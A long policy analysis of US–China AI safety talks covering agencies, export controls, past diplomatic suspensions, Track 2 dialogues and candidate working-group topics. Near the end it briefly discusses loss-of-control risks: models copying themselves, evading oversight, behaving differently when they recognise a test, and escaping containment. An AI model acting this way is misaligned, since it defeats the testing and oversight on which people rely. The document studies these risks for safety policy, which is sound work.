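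Critics worry that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention. The change could help or hurt talks with China. Testers close to the president can speak with more authority, but Chinese specialists have little reason to accept results that nobody outside the government can see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern at home, arguing that the public should not have to take AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

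In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which comes closest to being a single body in charge of the subject. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force combines security, diplomacy and access to the president, but it gives no one the power to license a model, and the administration does not seem to want that power. At the launch of a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, Vance praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An intelligence chief is also an awkward host for talks with Chinese engineers. For much the same reason, Asia Society had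 doubted that the NSA belonged in the first rounds of the dialogue.

The Treasury is mainly responsible for talking to China about AI. Bessent leads the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of, and he has a long-standing interest in the technology. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his small staff has to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

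### The question in Beijing

A Chinese company with the same model would face a compulsory check, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires developers of large language models to carry out security assessments. The CAC's filing system is also the main clearance for generative AI services. In this respect Beijing has more control over release than Washington does. But the CAC mainly regulates online content, data and algorithms, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A model could satisfy the CAC in all three areas and still help someone attack a power grid.

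The people who could test for that mostly work in research institutes. Some of the best-known institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts launched in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own, though foreigners sometimes mistake it for China's version of CAISI. Members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do test models. They have also published risk frameworks and signed statements with Western scientists, but they have no authority to negotiate or stop a release. They also seem to lack arrangements with security agencies for testing models under classified conditions.

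The table shows where the main functions sat in early December 2026.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISSI; the nuclear security administration for nuclear risks; security agencies for classified cyber tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, several of them in CnAISDA |
| Judging security threats | NSA and other intelligence agencies; the cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
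| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the planning commission (NDRC) |
| Talks with the other country | Treasury, with the State Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry through trade talks; the foreign ministry |
| Final decisions | The president; no agency licenses models | The CAC for public services; Xi and the senior party leadership above it |

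The Chinese ministries answer to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior post on the party commission above the CAC. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, and another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees industry. He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, handles finance and the US trade talks. His personal network gives him influence in the NDRC, but he doesn't oversee the office that clears AI services. Brookings reported a rumour in July that China might send Cai to the first round, which would have brought the talks closer to the CAC, but the trade negotiators handled them instead.

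The foreign ministry has even less power. It represents China in international forums on AI, but it lacks the rank to direct the other ministries and the staff to assess a frontier model. It relies heavily on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua University.

### What the companies know

Both governments depend on private companies for much of what they know about frontier models. Asia Society says the deepest expertise is in small teams at the leading laboratories. For example, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked together on software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and other companies are now learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CnAISDA's members have good relations with China's leading laboratories, but their testers do not seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI's testers have.

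This is a problem for negotiators because a government cannot share what it does not have. If Bessent promised to exchange methods for testing models before release, as he has said he expects to, his officials would need companies to hand over some of those methods, and the companies compete with the Chinese developers who might receive them. Officials in Beijing can also take the companies' closeness to the US government as evidence that American laboratories have become part of the national security state.

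### How the gap stalls a dialogue

Suppose the first serious question in a technical session comes from a Chinese official, who asks at what level of cyber ability the United States would want a model held back. The American testers cannot answer because the threshold is classified. The Treasury officials could ask for permission to disclose it, but the NSA would have good reasons to object, since disclosure would reveal something about American cyber operations. The Chinese side would struggle to answer the same question, because no Chinese agency is clearly responsible for setting such a threshold. The meeting would end with neither side having an answer, and both delegations would go home to consult.

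The two sides might also come prepared to discuss different things. The June executive order deals mainly with cyber risks. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model, and in Washington that can sound like a request for American technology.

The institutional gap may be only a symptom, since governments build institutions for things they care about, and Xi could presumably name a lead agency for frontier AI whenever he liked. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are still fundamental, but argues that fragmented agencies explain why so little work follows even when leaders have the political will. The record since 2024 gives this some support. Both governments were able to publish the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, which needed no model testing, threshold or staff. The incident channel does need staff, because someone has to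 judge at short notice whether a model's behaviour is serious enough to report. More than two months after announcing the channel, neither government has said who will do this. They may have decided privately, but one would expect this sort of delay if no one were in charge.

### Who went to Geneva

Accounts of the 2024 Geneva meeting disagree about whether the American side relied on technical experts. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political officials. Asia Society says both sides relied on generalists, and that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of American administration.

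The two accounts agree on who led the American delegation: Brookings names Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, and Asia Society gives their posts. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The American leaders had technology in their job titles and their Chinese counterparts did not, which fits the Brookings account. But Chhabra trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, and neither ran an organisation that tested models, so Asia Society's version describes the leadership more accurately. Specialists may well have accompanied them, but we can't tell from the leaders' names.

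Neither explanation of what went wrong is entirely convincing. China's complaint about technology controls was government policy, so a delegation of Chinese engineers would probably have had instructions to raise it too. The American testing centre survived the change of president, under a new name, while the envoy's post disappeared, which suggests that technical institutions last longer than diplomatic appointments. But the new administration did not want to continue the dialogue in 2025, and better-qualified delegates would not have changed that.

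### When a dispute elsewhere stops the talks

Talks can also stop over something unrelated to their subject. Diplomats call this linkage, and the United States and China have a long history of it.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had meant to hit a different building, but many people in China did not believe this. Beijing suspended military exchanges and its dialogues on arms control and human rights, and negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization stalled.

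On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. This time most of the suspensions came from Washington, where the Pentagon cut military contacts and reviewed the remaining ones case by case. Officials from both countries still met that September to discuss the collision under an existing agreement on safety at sea.

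In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and drug control.

| Dispute | Talks affected | Approximate time until they resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, May 1999 | World Trade Organization entry | 4 months |
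| | Defence talks | 8 months |
| | Arms control and non-proliferation | 14 months |
| | Human rights | 29 months |
| EP-3, April 2001 | Annual defence talks | 20 months |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | Climate change | 3 months, when the leaders agreed to restart |
| | Defence policy | 17 months |
| | Narcotics | 18 months |
| | Safety at sea | 20 months |
| | Theatre commanders | 25 months |

Beijing was quickest to resume talks that it had its own reasons to want. It badly wanted to join the World Trade Organization, and it gains from looking cooperative on climate change. It held out longest on human rights after the Belgrade embassy bombing and on contact between theatre commanders after the Pelosi visit, and Washington tends to value both more than Beijing does. Beijing has also sometimes left American crisis calls unanswered. The most worrying precedent for AI is China's cancellation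 of the talks on safety at sea, which were narrow, practical, run by working-level officers and meant to prevent accidents that neither country wanted.

Suspensions are common enough that anyone designing a channel should expect one. China also broke off security talks over American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008, 2010 and 2024, which makes six interruptions in the 26 years from 1999 to 2024. If the risk is the same every year, at 6/26 or about 23 percent, a new channel has about a 27 percent chance of completing its first five years without an interruption (0.77⁵). This estimate is rough because tension comes in waves and AI talks might be less exposed to outside disputes than military talks are. No such dispute has formally stopped AI talks so far.

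### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The outside dispute most likely to make talks lapse is over chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese officials want the restrictions lifted. Bessent said in an interview carried by AsiaOne that the best chip China can now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese companies have also been renting better chips in data centres abroad, which the earlier rules did not prevent.

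On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close that gap. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need licences, because American officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert them from there. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. It replaces a Biden-era licensing rule that Commerce stopped enforcing in early 2025, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

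The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department therefore offers China a dialogue on AI and also helped write the latest restriction on China's access to computing power. This has some advantages, since he knows what both policies are meant to do, but it also makes it hard for Chinese officials to believe that the two are unrelated.

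The next day, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials had been preparing for a response. But Xi received Trump warmly on the Thursday, and Ng describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The chip dispute was no closer to being resolved, but it did not stop the meeting or keep AI out of it.

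This is good evidence that a new chip restriction does not automatically end contact, but the test was easy. Xi was hosting leaders from across the Asia-Pacific and would have embarrassed himself by cancelling. A Chinese ministry can postpone a session between mid-level officials with almost no consequences and without giving a reason. The separate AI exchange promised for November would be a better test, but no public report shows that it took place. The chip rule would not explain a missed exchange very well, because the governments had already let half of November pass without announcing a date. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the meeting, analysts still counted the new curbs among the main threats to the détente.

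### Whether to keep chips off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of AI talks. They argue that the talks should be an exchange of technical practices in which neither side makes concessions, so there is nothing to trade for chips. In return, the United States would not use the talks to slow China down, for example by pressing it to give up open-weight models. Keeping chips out of the talks also widens support in Washington. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter controls, supports safety talks provided they do not cover chips.

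The objection is that China will not treat the two subjects as separate, even if the agenda does not include both. In Geneva its delegation raised the controls anyway. Chinese officials see American chip policy as an attempt to hold back their AI industry, so they will question why they should discuss that industry's safety with the people responsible for the policy. American officials sometimes encourage this link. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, but also that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

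The events of 2026 favour MacCarthy and Schonander, at least for modest talks. Bessent and He left chip controls out of their discussion in New York and still agreed to keep talking. China may also have less to gain than it did in 2024 by withholding talks to win concessions. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while the country builds its own chip industry. But he has an interest in making the controls sound painless, and the new rule covers better chips that Chinese companies clearly want to use. The case for separation gets much weaker if the two governments discuss limits on computing power. A registry of chips would show what export controls had kept out of China and what smugglers had brought in, so Beijing would be foolish to sign one without discussing the controls.

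An agenda also sets only what delegates discuss once they meet. A different agenda could not have saved the talks on safety at sea in 2022, because the agenda was not in dispute. Even a purely technical meeting runs into export controls. Since 2025, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has been on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. Before its researchers could compare testing software with their American counterparts, US officials would have to decide whether sharing the software counted as an export.

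## The argument for starting with technical working groups

Export rules complicate even a meeting of engineers, but many specialists in US-China relations still think a meeting of engineers is the best place to start. They favour a bottom-up approach, in which technical exchanges come first and wider political agreements grow out of them. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Experts who work on a narrow problem can exchange useful information even when their governments are rivals.
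2. If the same people keep meeting, they develop shared terms and shared ways of measuring risk.
3. Shared terms and measurements help each government judge what the other intends and whether it is keeping its word.
4. Leaders can then make political agreements that would otherwise have been too vague or too risky.

Each of the four steps depends on the one before it, so the whole argument is weaker than any single step. If each step has a 70 percent chance of working once the previous one has, the chance of reaching a political agreement this way is about 24 percent (0.7⁴). The early steps may still be worth taking even if the later ones fail. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen is useful to a country even if it never signs an agreement.

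### Where each step could fail

A narrow problem is a good starting point only if both governments care about it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese regulators still concentrate on whether AI-generated content complies with state rules. It predicts that proposals about loss of control will make little headway, and that joint work against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. A working group on loss of control could therefore interest only one government, even if it were narrow, technical and well run.

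The first step also depends on experts being able to discuss a danger without spreading it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because there is no agreed unit for either safety or capability. An official who has to approve an exchange would be relying on judgement, and might find it easier to refuse.

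The best evidence for the second step comes from a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, a 2025 Brookings panel discussion, participants said they had found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they formed a working group on terminology and published a glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the group, said its members wanted a common definition of "meaningful human control" and also wanted to understand why the two countries defined it differently.

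This kind of work is slow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the group took encouragement from the glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. Frontier AI is developing too fast for a glossary that takes ten years. Shared measurements are also harder to produce than shared terms, because two teams can print different definitions side by side, but a common test has to give both teams the same result.

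The terms also have to reach the people who write rules. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology. But Li finds that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards body. Li proposes that both countries appoint people to link the unofficial dialogues with their standards bodies.

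The third step works only if what experts know reveals something about what their government will do. Sheehan claims only that American officials, who cannot take a Chinese assurance on trust, can usually tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Such a conversation can give them confidence in the other side's understanding of the risk, but not in its intentions.

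Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said that before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. He worried that if each country believed the other did not understand these failures, both would have a reason to cut corners and rush out military systems. The memos gave participants an answer to people at home who made that argument. In the trust game, the memos would raise each side's estimate that the other understands the danger, but they would not show that a government that understands the danger will hold back.

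Agreeing on terms may also not make compliance any easier to judge. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, recalled that governments spent years on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace but lacked the technology to verify them, so they accused each other of violations. Lu concluded that technical safety work is a better starting point than norms. This history also suggests that talks about AI will produce accusations if verification methods do not keep up.

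Western participants also have difficulty interpreting what Chinese experts tell them. China Media Project points out that the Communist Party's political goals constrain individual scientists and companies. Yaqi Li says Western researchers therefore have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a state message. A state message would be less useful as science, but it might be better evidence of what Beijing intends.

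The fourth step assumes that misunderstanding is a large part of what prevents agreement. If leaders in either country think winning the race is worth more than mutual restraint, better information about each other will not change their minds. Leaders also have to hear what the experts have learned, which is uncertain in both capitals because of the expertise-authority gap that Asia Society describes.

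### Experts and the interests of states

The bottom-up approach draws on a theory about how experts influence governments. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share a policy goal, standards for judging evidence and beliefs about what causes a problem. He argued that governments facing a complex new problem are often unsure what their own interests require, so they turn to these experts for advice. The experts can then change a government's goals as well as its understanding of the problem.

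Haas's theory goes further than the trust game, in which each government knows its own payoffs and is unsure only about the other side. Under the theory, experts can change the payoffs, for example by persuading leaders in both countries that a race could end in disaster for everyone.

Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where the governments that gave ecologists influential posts adopted stronger controls. Emanuel Adler traced the idea of nuclear arms control to American strategists who won over their own government before the idea took hold in Moscow. In both cases, experts needed influence at home before they could help countries cooperate. Meetings between American and Chinese specialists may therefore achieve little if neither group has the attention of its own leaders.

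Related work looks at officials instead of scientists. In *A New World Order* (2004), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter described networks of regulators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts and coordinate policies without treaties. Bank supervisors did this in 1988, when the Basel Committee agreed on how much capital banks should hold and each country applied the standard through its own rules. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, suggest that US-China talks on AI could eventually grow into a wider network like this, provided it stays out of regulation. But China's internet regulator would have no exact American counterpart in such a network, because no US agency has its power to clear AI services before release.

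It is not clear that an epistemic community on AI exists. The evidence for one includes meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together five times between October 2023 and early 2026. It also includes the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed.

But Haas's definition requires shared beliefs about causes, and those are less secure. In the Brookings discussion of January 2025, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Dong said many Chinese experts did not accept that large language models were the only route to it, and Xiao described a fierce debate within China. The models of 2026 may have changed some of these views.

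Washington also has more than one group of experts. According to Yaqi Li, the people who join unofficial talks with China and those who brief Congress on AI strategy belong to largely separate professional circles. Haas explained why an uncertain government would ask for advice, but these two groups offer different advice, and the one that favours competition has better access to policymakers.

### Five versions of the proposal

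Advocates of modest talks disagree about what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies to meet often and share what they know about a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They reject Chris McGuire's suggestion that the talks should aim to place some constraints on both countries' models. They also think it is too early for the analyst Paul Triolo's plan to define red lines for managing crises. *International AI safety dialogues*, from the American think tank IAPS, similarly advises organisers of unofficial talks to encourage participants to look for the truth together instead of negotiating.

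Sheehan calls for "AI safety in parallel", a phrase that MacCarthy and Schonander partly adopt. The American and Chinese governments would each reduce risks because they think it is in their own interest, whatever the other does, and talks would help both do it better. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made inside the two countries. Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, for example, without copying its censorship. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips, Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away.

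Parallel action requires almost no trust, since neither side's steps depend on the other's. But it largely gives up on the fourth step of the argument. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, although they leave room for red lines after a long period of confidence-building. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough. Parallel action can produce better testing, but it is unlikely to produce a cap on training runs, because a country that adopts a cap alone falls behind.

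MacCarthy and Schonander offer the Lima pledge as a model. In their view, each leader already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so the governments negotiated only when and where to say so. This is plausible, but it also means the model applies narrowly, because few other limits on AI would require either country to give up so little.

Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, proposed starting with "selective sharing" at a panel in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. But Chan insisted on an official dialogue because, he said, Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

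Yaqi Li would start with joint research outside government, which foundations can pay for and universities can host without a diplomatic agreement. Li contrasts this with US-China cooperation on climate change, which relied on leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. Research on AI governance continued after the Geneva meeting, although the governments held no second round of official talks for more than two years.

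Chan and Li are each worried about a real risk. An official working group can lapse when a president loses interest, as the Geneva dialogue did, and unofficial researchers can meet for years without anyone in power reading their work. The two approaches can run side by side, and Kimmel suggests something close to this. Officials would form a working group on one or two subjects, start with information they lose little by sharing, and stay in closer touch with the unofficial dialogues.

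At the same October panel, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," Lewis replied. The two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, so Lewis prefers standards, principles and guidelines. Lewis's point about data is an argument for technical exchange, which could supply some of that data. Principles do not have to start with technical working groups, however, since ministers can agree on them at a summit, as they did at Bletchley.

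CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published shortly before the Geneva meeting, addresses the problem of unrelated complaints. It expected China to complain about export controls and the United States to raise the use of AI in human rights abuses. It recommended that the group let each side raise these subjects, accept that it cannot resolve them and move on quickly, rather than try to ban them. This is more realistic than expecting either delegation to stay silent.

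### Kimmel's poll of experts

Kimmel's 2026 poll, in which former US officials valued cooperation on AI but doubted that talks would succeed, also gives some idea of which topics governments might make progress on. The seven former officials, who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

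The former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- preventing current or near-future models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats;
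- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- renewed discussions of nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends beginning with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. But the former officials gave none of the three a better than even chance. The software topic, which they did think feasible, is not among the four leading topics. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with it but that it would need close cooperation.

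The former officials' confidence about nuclear risk fits poorly with a purely bottom-up approach. Nuclear risk is one of the most sensitive subjects on the list, and Biden and Xi had already made a pledge about it. If the officials rated it highly because of that pledge, their answers support Chan's demand for approval from the top more than they support starting with narrow, technical subjects.

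The poll is weak evidence because both groups were small and Kimmel recruited them largely through personal contacts. In a group of seven, one changed answer could alter a result. If "better than even" means an average above 3, a single official who switched from 2 to 4 could raise a topic's average from 2.86 to 3.14.

The choice of topics probably affected the results too. Kimmel took them from press coverage of the new dialogue and from an existing paper on promising subjects for US-China talks, so it is not surprising that both groups found them valuable. Kimmel did not poll a matching group of former Chinese officials, whose views on feasibility matter just as much. The gap between the two groups could arise because the former officials have seen many talks fail, or because people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably believed in them to begin with.

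### What unofficial talks have contributed

According to Kimmel, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on the subject between China and the West. The best documented is the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, which private foundations paid for. By January 2025 it had held 11 rounds, in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The participants published nothing for the first few years.

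Participants say the dialogue's exercises made sensitive subjects easier to discuss. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about AI accidents in which nobody could tell whether the United States or China was responsible. At the in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. They managed to discuss how AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, a subject Schneider had not been sure they were ready for. Brookings' account of these exercises comes from people who ran or joined them, but anyone can read the glossary. Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims, but acknowledged that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

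Other unofficial talks have produced written results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an eighth round of talks, held in Beijing, where former officials, academics and people from industry discussed subjects including semiconductors. Such a text shows that informed people from both countries can agree on wording, but it is much harder to find out whether any official used it.

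The strongest claim of influence concerns the Lima pledge. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said the participants had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He was "proud" that Biden and Xi had then endorsed the principle. The timing is consistent with his account, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before, so Beijing's public position had changed.

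But there are other explanations. A year before Lima, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China already seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and that the Biden administration was pushing hard for international norms on military AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the official Geneva meeting with a later agreement, presumably the same pledge. Unofficial talks, official talks and each government's caution may all have helped. No public record shows which mattered most, or that Biden's or Xi's staff drew on the participants' work.

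A second claim, made in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, is that these dialogues helped prepare the Geneva meeting. If so, they did not prepare it well. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 panel and takes part in the dialogue, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment gives much the same account. By then American and Chinese experts had been meeting for more than four years, and some of them could presumably have predicted the mismatch.

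The September 2026 incident channel raises the same problem. Before the Beijing summit in May, Chan had called for official channels on AI risks and limited sharing of information about incidents. Both governments accepted the idea of official channels four months later. But analysts had been discussing an AI hotline since at least 2024, so Bessent's staff could have got the idea from many sources.

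The influence of Track 2 talks is hard to trace, partly because they let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", as R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, put it. Officials who borrow an idea have little reason to say where they found it. Edelman also said that people in government lack the time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, which makes it plausible that they rely on outsiders who have it. His view is informed, but he has a stake in the work.

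Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former officials justify official AI talks by the insight Washington can gain into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In China Focus, Yaqi Li similarly argues that Americans should regard unofficial research cooperation as "intelligence, not concession". This argument may win over sceptics in Congress, but it could make the talks less useful, because Chinese experts who hear that Americans value them as a source of intelligence have a good reason to say less.

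Most of this record concerns people who do not test or build AI models. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that participants in recent Track 2 talks on AI were mostly foreign-policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry. Xu and Sun wanted more of both, so that the talks could move from geopolitics to solving technical problems. The glossary that diplomats and scholars built is therefore only indirect evidence that model testers could build a shared test.

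The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to the technical version, since leading researchers take part and, according to Yaqi Li, some of them advise their governments. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI development, including systems that copy themselves without human approval and systems that help develop weapons. By December 2026, neither government had accepted any of the five as a limit in an agreement with the other.

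## What a first working group could do: incident warnings and shared testing methods

A government that accepts a red line has to give something up. A first working group could start with tasks that require smaller concessions, such as warning each other about accidents or agreeing on how to run a test. Its members would still need to choose topics that matter to both governments, produce something they can use, and do not help a rival build dangerous models or learn secrets.

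### What both countries worry about

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared interests by comparing 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages and marked 430 passages by the risk or policy tool each discussed. Two authors then graded how far the countries agreed. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant that the two countries mostly saw the subject differently.

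| Overlap | Risks | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing officials, companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; failures in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
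| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The countries agree most about ordinary product quality, and only partly about the dangers that talks on frontier AI are supposed to address. Chemical weapons are one example. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its model tests but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test catches a model that gives out a forbidden recipe, whereas the Biden administration wanted to know how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

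Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and criminals. They would leave reliability to standards bodies. An earlier version of the work, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues' *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), set aside subjects that seemed too sensitive or too closely linked to existing disputes, so its list favours topics that diplomats can discuss over the most urgent ones.

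The evidence is also dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the study relies heavily on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The authors settled disagreements over grades by discussion and did not calculate how often their readers agreed. They caution that common ground does not show where a dialogue would do the most good.

### What an exchange could give away

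*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperating. Joint work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival an opening for sabotage.

The paper argues that verification research and shared protocols carry less risk than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A protocol is a written procedure, such as a rule for reporting incidents, and it mostly records what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder to share because testers use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A tester who shares a new technique of this kind may improve the rival's models. The paper supports these judgements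 with reasoning rather than measurements, and it does not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation.

The table rates four common proposals against all these criteria. The ratings are rough.

| Subject | Shared interest | Use to both sides now | Risk of improving a rival's capabilities | Risk of exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | High | High | High for test questions, low for test design | High, since some results are classified |
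| Cyber defence | Mixed, since both governments also attack | High | High | High |
| Loss of control | Growing but uneven | High | Low for containment and monitoring | Moderate |
| Verification research | Low until both want limits | Low for now | Low | Moderate |

Interest is strongest in biological misuse, which former officials and safety specialists in Kimmel's poll ranked near the top. But the questions used to test models for this risk can be dangerous to share, so the working group could exchange only the design of the tests. For example, the two sides could compare how they recruit volunteers, what the volunteers may look up, and how much better volunteers with a model must do than those without one before the model is considered dangerous.

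Cooperation on cyber defence, by contrast, would be useful immediately, but when one country reports a software flaw for repair, the other can exploit it until the repair is ready. The two sides could safely share fixes for open-source software that both use, since the fixes become public anyway. Sharing anything about power grids or government networks would give an attacker the information they need.

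In 2024, loss of control looked like a poor topic for a first working group. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China that year about models copying themselves or evading oversight, but far more discussion of it in the United States. The incidents of 2026 have made the topic more practical. China Daily reports that at a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to build test environments that keep a model contained, and on how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. Knowing how to build a more secure test environment does little to make a model more capable. A detailed account of how a model escaped is riskier to share, because it can also serve as instructions for an attack.

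Verification research is probably the safest subject and the least urgent. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues warn, though, that a government could hide a back door in a jointly designed device. They suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. The larger problem is that neither government has accepted a limit that would need checking.

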